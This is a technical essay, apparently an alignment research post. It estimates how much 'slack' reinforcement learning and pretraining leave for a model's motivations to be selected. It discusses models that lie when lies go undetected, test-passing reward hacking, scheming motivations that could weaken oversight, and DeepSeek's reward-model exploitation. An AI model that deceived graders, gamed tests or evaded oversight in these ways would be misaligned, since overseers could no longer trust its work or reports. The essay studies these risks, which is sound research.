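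Whether an AI would end up with good motivations when there is slack depends on which other motivations the slack allows. Carlsmith mentions, as a possible reply to his own objection, that "just be honest" may be a simpler or more natural policy than its rivals. When raters reward some lies, the highest-scoring policy is to be honest except where a lie would go undetected and score higher. A model that follows this policy has to recognise those cases and keep its stories consistent, much as a murderer has to invent an alibi while an innocent person can just remember where they were. Carlsmith expects this extra work to hurt deceptive policies most when there is little slack. Even then, training would still favour a lie that raised the score by more than the extra work lowered it.

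Honesty's simplicity may give it only a small advantage in training, though. Carlsmith roughly estimates that representing a concept as complex as honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, and a model that lies well needs the concept too. An honest model might need less capacity because it doesn't have to decide when to lie, but nobody has shown that the difference is large. If training has enough slack that small differences in reward don't determine which motivations it selects, a small difference in simplicity may not either.

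A better reason for optimism is that honesty may already be common before reinforcement learning begins. Carlsmith notes that various people seem to settle on being honest even though it doesn't always benefit them, and pretraining teaches a model to imitate people. Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers can make the intended motivations salient to a model, for instance by describing them in a specification, but they expect imitation to have less influence as developers use more reinforcement learning. On this view, slack mostly preserves the model's existing inclinations, so it helps only if they are better than the ones the grader rewards.

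The motivations a model learns by imitation aren't always good. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in a comment on *We need to RL less*, thinks that learning by imitation gives models some human niceness and that reinforcement learning dilutes it. But he also points to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 2023, which by his account had no reinforcement learning and was badly misaligned in a very human way.

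## Measuring slack: a small advantage against noise and other forces

Carlsmith describes slack only as high or low. For a particular training run, one can estimate how big the reward gap (the difference in average reward between two motivations) has to be before training selects for the motivation with the higher reward. The estimate depends on how noisy the updates are, whether the developers penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and when they stop training.

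### Telling 71 per cent from 70

Suppose that one motivation leads a coding assistant to pass 70% of its tasks and another leads it to pass 71%. Each update uses a batch of 1,000 episodes, and each motivation drives 500 of them. A motivation that passes with probability $q$ has a pass rate with variance $q(1-q)/n$ over $n$ episodes. The variances of the two pass rates add, so the observed gap has a standard deviation of

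$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{500}} \approx 0.029.$$

The noise is nearly three times the true gap of 0.01. In about 35 out of 100 batches, the worse motivation scores higher and the update favors it.

Averaging over $k$ batches leaves the gap alone and divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$. The signal reaches twice the noise after about 34 batches, when the combined push has the right sign about 98% of the time. (Twice is only a convention, and nothing special happens at that point.)

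Now suppose that the better motivation drives only one episode in 1,000, so a typical batch contains one such episode. If that episode passes, the observed gap is about +0.30, and if it fails, the gap is about −0.70. The gap averages 0.01, but the signal takes roughly 8,200 batches to reach twice the noise. If the rare motivation is the worse one, it takes about 8,400. Either case requires more than eight million episodes. By comparison, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps of 512 episodes each, or about 5.3 million episodes.

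The softmax model of the two motivations gives the same result. If the shares barely change, the total push after $N$ episodes has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}{\sigma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, $p$ is the share of one motivation, $1-p$ is the share of the other, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward on a single episode, here about 0.46. The learning rate cancels out because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

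The same gap can be much easier to detect when rewards vary less. The test-passer and the task-doer from the earlier example also differ by 0.01, but they get identical rewards on 99 tasks out of 100. With 500 episodes each, the standard deviation of their gap is 0.0045, so a single batch is enough for the signal to reach twice the noise. Training can therefore act much more easily on a difference that comes from a few clear-cut cases than on a slight difference in general competence.

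Training a real network is usually noisier than these examples suggest, especially on long tasks. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) considers a coding agent that takes many turns, few of which affect the result. Choosing which file to patch matters a lot, while running the full test suite instead of one failing test usually makes no difference. Common algorithms give every turn in an episode the same grade, so the routine turns contribute nothing to the update on average but still add noise. Compared with an ideal method that grades each turn separately, the signal-to-noise ratio is worse by a factor that grows as $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that matter. If $\rho$ falls from one in four to one in a hundred because the agent takes more routine turns, the ratio becomes about five times worse, and training needs 25 times as many episodes to compensate.

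Pernot and Retault tested this rule in an artificial environment where they could set $\rho$ directly, and it explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio. The rule overstates the problem when a model's behavior on routine turns has become fixed, as it tends to late in training. The rule also describes the gradient as a whole, but the extra noise affects selection between two motivations only if the routine choices share parameters with whatever distinguishes those motivations.

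*GradAlign* (2026) measured gradient noise in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It estimated how well each training problem's gradient aligned with the gradient from a separate set of problems, then repeated the estimates with fresh samples. The correlation between the two rounds of estimates was only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, and 0.79 with 512. Developers often sample only 8 or 16 responses per problem, but each update averages over many problems, so it is less noisy than the estimate for any one of them.

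The episodes in a batch aren't fully independent either. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that sampling eight responses per prompt gave a noisier update than sampling one response per prompt from eight times as many prompts. A thousand attempts at a few dozen tasks therefore give a noisier update than one attempt at each of a thousand tasks, so 34 batches is an optimistic figure.

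### The noise scale of gradient descent

Besides hiding a small advantage, noise can have lasting effects, because an update from an unlucky batch changes the model that produces the next batch. Researchers first studied this kind of disturbance in ordinary SGD.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analysed SGD with a constant learning rate. Near a minimum of the loss, the parameters don't settle but keep wandering around it, and how far they wander depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to the rest of training. They treated the error in each gradient as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and the updates as small steps of a continuous process. This gave them a noise scale of

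$$g \approx \frac{\eta D}{B},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $D$ is the number of examples in the training set and $B$ is the batch size. Doubling the learning rate therefore adds as much noise as halving the batch. Many developers also use momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, and this divides the noise scale by $1-m$, where $m$ is the fraction carried over. At a typical value of 0.9, momentum makes the noise scale ten times larger.

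Smith and Le tested the formula on a small network that classified handwritten digits. For each learning rate, they found the batch size that gave the best accuracy on new images. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate across a hundredfold range, as expected if accuracy depends on the ratio between them.

They also related the noise scale to a temperature. If the noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, after enough training the probability of finding the model at any particular setting of its parameters would be proportional to $e^{-C/T}$, where $C$ is the total loss on the training set and $T$ is a temperature proportional to $g$. Two settings whose losses differ by much less than $T$ would then be about equally likely. Real gradient noise isn't uniform like this, and it tends to push SGD toward broad minima, where small changes in the parameters barely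 affect the loss. Training can therefore favor one setting over another even when the difference in their losses is small compared with the noise.

Later work limited the formula in several ways:

- Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, note that the continuous approximation has a formal justification only for tiny learning rates.
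- Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, explain why the simple ratio fails when the learning rate is large or the batch is small.
- *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a different rule for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter and are standard for language models. With Adam, a batch four times as large calls for only twice the learning rate.
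- *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns that two runs can share the same continuous equation while one of them moves through training several times faster.

After these corrections, nobody can calculate a language model's slack just by putting its learning rate into the formula. It's still a reasonable rule of thumb that larger steps and smaller batches make training noisier. Developers don't always want to remove this noise. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that models trained with small and moderate batches could do substantially better on new data than models trained with very large ones, even when the very large batches led to a lower training loss.

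In the softmax model, the effect on two competing motivations can be calculated. On average, each update moves the difference between their logits by $2\eta p(1-p)\Delta$ in favour of the better one. The random part of the move has variance $4\eta^2\sigma^2 p(1-p)/B$. A standard result for random walks with a steady drift then gives the probability that the better motivation's odds ever fall to $1/k$ of their starting value:

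$$k^{-B\Delta/(\eta\sigma^2)}.$$

Chance can rival selection when the gap is around $\eta\sigma^2/B$ or smaller. With batches of 8 episodes and a learning rate of 1 for the logits, this threshold is about 0.026, and a motivation with an advantage of 0.01 would have about a 42% chance of losing nine-tenths of its odds at some point. With batches of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.00002 and the chance of such a loss is negligible. The better motivation would then fail to spread only if the run ended too soon.

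Population genetics has a similar threshold. Each generation inherits only a sample of its parents' genes, so a gene can become more or less common by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations. *Molecular Population Genetics* puts the threshold where a mutation's advantage multiplied by the effective population size, $N_e$, equals one. $N_e$ is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. For a mutation with an advantage of 0.0001, drift outweighs selection if $N_e$ is 1,000, but selection outweighs drift if $N_e$ is a million. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* applies the same limit to harmful variants, which selection can't remove unless their disadvantage is large enough to outweigh drift. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* concludes that populations under identical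 selection can end up with different average traits just because they differ in $N_e$. In the softmax model, $B/(\eta\sigma^2)$ corresponds to the effective population size, so two developers could use the same rewards and still select with different precision.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Developers can also restrain training deliberately, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. For each response the new model gives, take the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, then average over responses. With a penalty of weight $b$, training maximises

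$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. It rewrites the objective as $b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Nothing the new model does can change the first term, and the divergence in the second is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the divergence is exactly zero and $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

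Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another cancels $Z$. A reward gap of $\Delta$ therefore multiplies the odds between the two options by $e^{\Delta/b}$ and no more, even if training runs forever. For a gap of 0.01, the weight of the penalty makes an enormous difference:

| Weight $b$ | Factor by which the odds change | Final share of an option that starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
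| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.001 | about 22,000 | 96% |
| 0 | no limit | 100% |

Recent recipes cover most of this range. *RECIPE* (2026), which trains models to plan procedures with the help of instructional videos, uses a weight of 0.04. *R³L* (2026) uses 0.01 for two of the standard methods in its comparison but no explicit penalty for its own method. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero and for the first stage of R1. At least four other recipes from 2026 set the weight to zero: *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026), *DeepTool* (2026), *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026). *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also drops the penalty, because applying it requires keeping a second model in memory for comparison,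 and the two models didn't fit on the project's two GPUs.

These few published research recipes are weak evidence about what the largest developers do, but they suggest that nobody should assume a strong penalty is in place.

Even a recipe that includes a penalty may not keep the model close to its starting point. DeepSeek replaced the comparison model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained. R1-Zero's run had 26 such stretches, and if each one reached its best policy, the factors would multiply. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a factor of 1.1 per stretch would grow to about 13 over the run. This is an upper limit, because 400 steps may not be enough to reach the best policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a penalty of 0.04 in some experiments, but measures how far the model has moved from the recent snapshot that generated the training data. Without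 this penalty, training collapsed when rewards were sparse, so its purpose there was to keep training stable.

The algorithm can also change the size of the gap. Many of these recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. DeepSeek's version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If about 70% of the responses pass, this division turns a gap of 0.01 into about 0.022. At a weight of 0.04, the odds would change by a factor of roughly 1.7 instead of 1.3.

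When two motivations usually produce the same behaviour, a penalty on behaviour also hinders a change in motivation much less than the table suggests. The table assumes that the gap of 0.01 applies to every choice, but the test-passer and the task-doer write the same code on 99 tasks out of 100, so moving from one to the other incurs no penalty on those tasks. On the hundredth task the gap is 1, so the odds change by a factor of $e^{1/b}$, which is about 22,000 even when the weight $b$ is 0.1. A penalty strong enough to hold back a slight general advantage could therefore still let test-passing take over almost completely.

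### Stopping early

The formula for the best policy under a penalty applies only if training runs long enough to reach that policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance.

Under the natural policy gradient without noise, stopping early and applying a penalty give exactly the same result, because this gradient doesn't slow down rare options. Training for $t$ steps changes the odds between two options by a factor of $e^{\eta t\Delta}$, and so does unlimited training with a penalty of weight $b = 1/(\eta t)$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, stopping after 400 steps is equivalent to a penalty of 0.025, and stopping after 4,000 steps to a penalty of 0.0025. Under the ordinary gradient the correspondence is only loose, because rare options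 move more slowly.

Many runs are short by this standard. The recipe in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* stops after 400 steps, and *DeepTool* allows at most 1,000.

DeepSeek kept part of R1's training short because it was worried about reward hacking. R1's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400. It had found that more steps with these rewards could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. In one experiment, the reward model's score went up while performance on competitive programming problems went down. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps using only rule-based rewards, such as whether an answer was correct. DeepSeek therefore left more slack where it trusted the grader less, and a single model could have little slack on mathematics and a lot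 on pleasing human readers.

### The smallest gap a run can act on

Given noise, penalties and early stopping, we can define the slack in a run as the smallest reward gap that training can reliably select on. Smaller gaps may still influence the model, but they can't be relied on to determine which motivation it ends up with.

The closest established idea is sample complexity, which *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) defines as the number of episodes an algorithm needs to learn a policy within a given distance of the best one. But a model can come close to the best average reward and still sometimes act on motivations that earn less. If its average reward is within 0.001 of the best possible, a motivation that earns 0.01 less than the best could still drive a tenth of its episodes, while one that earns 0.5 less could drive only one in 500.

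Rearranging the signal-to-noise formula gives an estimate of the smallest gap that stands out at twice the noise:

$$\Delta_{\min} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

A penalty also sets a minimum gap, which is $b\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ for a motivation with a starting share of $p$ to draw level with its rival. The table applies both formulas to a run of 5.3 million episodes, the size of R1-Zero's, on tasks that the model passes about 70% of the time. It assumes that the penalty compares the model with a fixed starting model.

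| Starting share of the better motivation | Gap that stands out from the noise | Gap needed to draw level, $b = 0.001$ | Gap needed to draw level, $b = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0008 | already level | already level |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.55 |

The gap has to exceed both minimums. These are rough figures, and they don't account for whether a steady push has time to grow into a large change. They also depend heavily on the starting share, which is their main weakness as a measure of slack. The same run could select on a gap of 0.0008 between two equally common motivations but not on one of 0.3 if the better motivation started at one in a million, since only about five examples of that motivation would appear in the whole run. So a run has a different amount of slack for each pair of motivations.

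Nobody knows the precise starting shares of motivations such as reward-seeking and scheming in a real model, and these shares change during training. Suppose a motivation starts at one in 1,000 and then becomes common for a reason other than its reward advantage, perhaps because training strengthens a related habit that uses the same parameters. A reward gap that was too small to matter at the start could then be large enough for training to act on.

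## Whether trillions of training tokens make tiny differences decisive

DeepSeek's run lasted 5.3 million episodes, but pretraining uses trillions of tokens. With that much data, even a tiny advantage might become decisive. If so, pretraining would have almost no slack, because it would select whichever motivation helped a model predict text even slightly better than the alternatives. To check this, we can first consider a learner that makes perfect use of every token, then ask how closely real training resembles it.

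### The odds for an ideal learner

An ideal Bayesian learner begins with prior odds between two hypotheses, A and B. It then multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to the data. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, multiplying probabilities means adding losses. If A's average loss per token is lower than B's by $\delta$, then after $n$ tokens

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\,e^{n\delta}.$$

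These losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Suppose A has an advantage of $10^{-9}$ nats per token. After a trillion tokens, $n\delta$ is 1,000 nats, which multiplies A's odds against B by about $10^{434}$. Now suppose A began with a handicap of 100 bits, perhaps because it is a more complicated hypothesis. That makes A about $10^{30}$ times less likely than B at the start, but 100 bits is only 69 nats, so A still ends up 931 nats ahead. Over the same trillion tokens, an advantage of about $7 \times 10^{-11}$ nats per token would offset the handicap.

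In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger says he has sometimes heard the claim that the inductive biases of training become negligible as datasets grow, which he thinks is quite wrong. He doesn't say who made the claim. Applied to AI motivations, it would mean that training on trillions of tokens finds the motivation with the lowest loss, however unlikely that motivation was to begin with.

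Hubinger's evidence is double descent. When researchers train larger models on the same data, the error on new data can fall, rise again around the size at which a model can just fit the training data perfectly, and then fall a second time. Past that size, every model fits the training data, so lower training loss can't explain the further improvement. Hubinger attributes the improvement to inductive bias, which leads larger models to simpler solutions.

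This is a good reply where several solutions fit the data equally well, but it doesn't settle what happens when one has a slightly lower loss. Language models don't predict their training text perfectly, and a commenter on the post points out that double descent disappears when developers stop training early. Another observes that inductive bias matters less with more data and more with a larger model, if the other is held fixed. Developers have increased both data and model size. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts GPT-4 at about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens, or ten tokens per parameter.

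### Which tokens depend on the motivation

An advantage of $10^{-9}$ nats per token could easily arise. Suppose that a motivation affects the model's predictions on one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 0.001 nats, which is the effect of raising the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.5005. The average reduction is $10^{-9}$ nats per token, and a trillion tokens include a million places where it occurs.

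By the same arithmetic, if the extra computation that scheming requires raised the loss by $10^{-9}$ nats per token, the ideal learner would reject the schemer just as strongly.

There may also be no difference to add up. A base model predicts text that other people wrote. Two base models could give the same probability to every token in that text, and still behave differently once they were coding assistants with a chance to weaken human oversight. Then $\delta$ is exactly zero, and the odds after a trillion tokens are the same as they were before the first. Only the prior, or in a real network the inductive bias, can favour one over the other, as Hubinger also assumes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*

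Real networks are unlikely to match so perfectly, but the differences between them may have nothing to do with motivation. Suppose that two models differ by about 0.01 nats on a typical token, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other. If these differences are independent, their sum over a trillion tokens has a standard deviation of 10,000 nats. If one model had an expected advantage of 1,000 nats over those tokens, the other would still do better about 46% of the time. The learner would probably still end up with enormous odds in favour of one of them, so the trillion tokens would be decisive, but mostly because of luck on predictions unrelated to the motivation.

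Training tokens also aren't independent pieces of evidence. Dependence between neighbouring words is no problem, since a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, but repetition across documents can reduce the evidence considerably. If every relevant passage appeared in a hundred near-identical copies, an ideal learner that recognised them as copies would count a trillion tokens as about ten billion. An advantage of $10^{-9}$ nats per token would then provide 10 nats, too little to overcome the handicap of 69.

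### The cost of complexity

The calculation so far treats each hypothesis as a single predictor with a fixed prior probability. In a neural network, many settings of the weights produce nearly the same behavior, so a hypothesis is more like a region of parameter space. A Bayesian learner has to add up the probability of all the settings in that region.

The statistician Sumio Watanabe worked out how this total changes with the amount of data, in a field now called singular learning theory. The free energy of a region $U$ is the negative logarithm of its total probability, leaving out a constant that is the same for every region. With a lot of data, it is approximately

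$$F_n(U) \approx n\,L_n(w) + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss at the best setting in the region. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable, and a difference of one nat in free energy changes the odds by a factor of $e$.

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures complexity. Some settings in the region have a loss within a small tolerance of the best, and halving that tolerance shrinks their volume by a factor of roughly $2^\lambda$. After $n$ tokens, the learner has mostly ruled out settings whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the best, so the remaining volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives $\lambda \log n$. A simple solution has a low $\lambda$ because it still works when many of its weights change slightly, while a complex one needs more of its weights to be set precisely.

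The cost of complexity therefore grows as data accumulate, whereas a prior handicap of 100 bits stays at 100 bits. Suppose that solution A has the advantage of $10^{-9}$ nats per token, but its $\lambda$ is higher than B's by 1,000:

| Training tokens | A's advantage from lower loss | Cost of A's extra complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1,000 nats | 27,600 nats | B, which is simpler |
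| 10 trillion | 10,000 nats | 29,900 nats | B, which is simpler |
| 100 trillion | 100,000 nats | 32,200 nats | A, which has the lower loss |

At a trillion tokens, A would need an advantage of more than about $2.8 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per token to win, which is 400 times the break-even point in the first calculation. But $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, so enough data will favour the lower loss. In this example, that happens at about 31 trillion tokens, which is a realistic amount, since Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes leading models as pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

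According to the theory, whether a tiny difference in loss matters depends on how much more complex one solution is than the other. Nobody has measured this for two motivations in a large language model, so the theory doesn't show that tiny differences are harmless. The formula is also an approximation for a fixed model and an ever larger dataset. With only ten tokens per parameter, it may not be accurate to within a few thousand nats.

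*You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies singular learning theory to alignment and emphasises that training may prefer a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one. It also relates Bayesian learning to data compression. On this view, the learner looks for the shortest combined description of the solution and of the data given the solution. A detail that slightly shortens the description of the data is worth including only if describing the detail takes less space than it saves.

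### Whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner

All of this concerns a learner that keeps track of every hypothesis at once, whereas SGD adjusts a single model slightly at each step. There is still some evidence that the two can reach similar results.

Chris Mingard and colleagues compared SGD directly with Bayesian inference in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained standard networks on a dataset many times until the networks made no training errors, and estimated how often SGD arrived at each function. They then estimated the Bayesian probability of each function, given a prior over functions and the requirement of zero training error. The two sets of probabilities correlated closely. Mingard's group concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", with smaller differences that depend on the details of the optimiser.

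Every function in the comparison had zero training error, so the experiments tested which solution SGD tends to find when several fit the data perfectly. They did not test whether SGD would replace a simple solution with a more complex one whose loss is a billionth of a nat lower.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. They changed the network's prior by changing how it was set up, and estimated how well functions of different complexity fitted the data. Multiplying the prior by this fit accurately predicted what SGD-trained networks learned. This supports the idea of a trade-off between fit and simplicity, at least in small networks. For the trillion-token argument to work, such predictions would also have to hold for language models,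 and be vastly more precise.

There is reason to doubt that training is sensitive to such small differences. The idealised SGD that Smith and Le described samples from a Bayesian posterior only at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 100, the 1,000 nats from the data would count as only 10, while the handicap from a region's small volume would stay the same. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, SGD likewise imitates a Bayesian learner only if the learning rate and other settings are chosen for that purpose, whereas developers choose them to get a capable model.

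Ordinary training also shows a limit on what additional tokens can do. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, notes that when developers pretrain for a long time at one learning rate and then suddenly lower it, the loss drops sharply within hundreds or thousands of steps, then levels off again. The essay compares the loss to a landscape of valleys within valleys, where noisy updates make the model bounce over the entrances to the narrower ones. Better solutions were already nearby, but more tokens at the old learning rate would have done little to help the model reach them. An ideal learner would have kept gaining precision with every token.

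SGD also can't accumulate evidence for a solution the model hasn't begun to form. A Bayesian learner updates every hypothesis from the first token onward, while SGD computes gradients only at the model's current parameters. Suppose a motivation depends on a concept the model acquires nine-tenths of the way through a trillion-token run. At most the last hundred billion tokens can strengthen that motivation, and at $10^{-9}$ nats each they provide 100 nats, instead of the 1,000 that the full run would provide.

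These results suggest that SGD roughly approximates a Bayesian learner, so it is reasonable to expect SGD to favor simple solutions that fit well. But an exponent of 1,000 nats depends on adding up a trillion tiny contributions without losing any, and the approximation is least trustworthy for that kind of sum.

### Simple policies that earn less reward

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a January 2026 paper by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, extends Watanabe's analysis to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, written $G$, which is the best possible average reward minus the average reward the policy actually earns. The observations are now whole episodes rather than tokens. The free energy keeps the same form:

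$$F_n(U) \approx n\,G_n(w) + \lambda \log n.$$

A simple policy can therefore be more probable than a complex one that earns more reward, provided the difference in $\lambda$ is greater than $n/\log n$ times the difference in regret. For 5.3 million episodes, $n/\log n$ is about 342,000. A policy that earned 0.01 less reward per episode would be more probable only if its $\lambda$ were lower by more than about 3,400. If it earned 0.0001 less, a difference of about 34 would be enough.

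These numbers are less reliable than the ones for pretraining, because reward has no natural conversion into nats. A language model's loss is already the logarithm of a probability, but for reinforcement learning the paper assumes that probability is proportional to $e^{-\text{regret}}$. If developers gave 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1, the same behaviour would count as ten times as much evidence, unless the learner's temperature changed to match.

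The paper tests the theory on an agent that moves a mouse through a small grid to reach some cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. Across 25 runs, the agents tended to go through three stages:

| Stage | Behaviour | Average estimate of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
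| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The agents stayed in the first two stages for a long time and changed quickly between stages. Each change lowered the regret and raised the estimate of $\lambda$. A run stopped during the second stage would have produced an agent that went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In episodes where the cheese was in the corner, that agent would have collected it reliably and looked as if it wanted cheese.

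The reward gap affected how long this mistake lasted. With more cheese outside the corner, agents lost more reward by heading for the corner, and under some settings they skipped the second stage entirely. When cheese is only in the corner, training doesn't push an agent to learn anything else. The experiment is a small example of slack, because a policy that earned less than the best one persisted for a while, and did so more easily when it gave up less reward.

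This result is weaker evidence that Bayesian learning explains the stages. The softmax formula also produces plateaus, because a better option with a tiny share grows very slowly at first. Later policies in the grid are more complex by almost any measure, since going to the cheese requires finding out where it is. The rise in $\lambda$ fits the theory but doesn't rule out these simpler explanations.

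The paper's theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy would expect to earn from the same starting point. This holds for the grid, where every move has a predictable result. It could hold for a coding assistant if the hidden tests always gave the same result on the same code. A grader that sometimes passes bad work by chance would break the assumption, because a lucky episode could earn more than the best policy's average.

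If the theory carries over to large models, simplicity won't necessarily favour safe motivations. The paper suggests that an agent trained in many different environments might find it simpler to gather resources everywhere than to learn a separate strategy for each environment. Gathering resources could then be more probable than learning separate strategies, even if it earned less reward. Doing the task as intended may be simpler than either, but the grid experiment can't show which is simplest for a language model.

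### How much evidence each stage of training provides

A reinforcement learning run supplies far less evidence than pretraining because each episode may receive only one grade. Thinking Machines counts one bit for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining on ten trillion tokens provides up to 30 trillion bits, nearly six million times as many.

Thinking Machines also ran an experiment that supports the low figure for reinforcement learning. It used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. On about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, pass-or-fail grades could provide at most about 320,000 bits. Training a LoRA with only 3 million weights worked as well as training all 8 billion weights of the same model, so whatever the model learned from those grades could fit in a very small space.

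*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives a good reason to think that reinforcement learning may do more than make minor adjustments to motivations determined by pretraining. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. It also tends to work better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides feedback on every token. The essay explains both facts by how relevant the information is to the task. Most pretraining tokens have little to do with succeeding at any particular task, so their effects on that task are mostly noise. A grade in reinforcement learning carries information about success itself, though at most one bit.

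The essay assumes for simplicity that the grader rewards the right thing. If the grader is flawed, the same precision favours whichever motivation the flaw rewards. In the coding example, one test in a hundred is faulty, so a run of 5.3 million episodes would include about 53,000 in which passing the test earns the reward and doing the task doesn't. A trillion tokens of text on which both motivations lead to the same predictions would be much weaker evidence of which one earns more reward.

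Pretraining can still have a large effect on motivations by changing how common they are when reinforcement learning begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by varying the amount of text about AI systems in a model's pretraining data. Adding documents in which AIs behave well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9% and lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. The advantage shrank but persisted after further training. The added documents changed the model's predictions about how an AI would behave, which is a much more direct influence than a tiny difference in loss between two hidden motivations.

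A change in a motivation's starting odds can matter as much as a lot of later training. Although raising a motivation from odds of one in a million to even odds takes only 20 of the 5.3 million bits that R1-Zero's grades could have carried, a motivation that rare would drive only about five of the run's episodes. Documents that made it a thousand times more common would raise that number to about 5,300.

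## Whether weak pressure adds up over a long reinforcement learning run

Suppose a motivation drives 5,300 of 5.3 million episodes, a share of 0.001, and earns slightly more reward than its rival, so that the average update favours it a little. The time it takes to catch up depends heavily on the learning rule. Under two rules that lead to the same winner, that time can differ by a factor of 70, and in the faithful-or-hack example by a factor of more than 10,000.

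### Time to parity under two learning rules

Let $p$ be the share of episodes driven by the better motivation, $1-p$ the share driven by its only rival, and $\Delta$ the reward gap between them. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are about −6.9 at $p = 0.001$ and zero at parity ($p = 0.5$). Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1 one unit takes ten updates.

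Biologists and game theorists use a rule called replicator dynamics to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write it as

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of type $i$, $r_i$ its payoff and $J$ the average payoff. Dividing by $\pi_i$ shows that the logarithm of each share grows at the rate $r_i - J$. Subtracting one motivation's growth from the other's cancels $J$ and leaves

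$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta.$$

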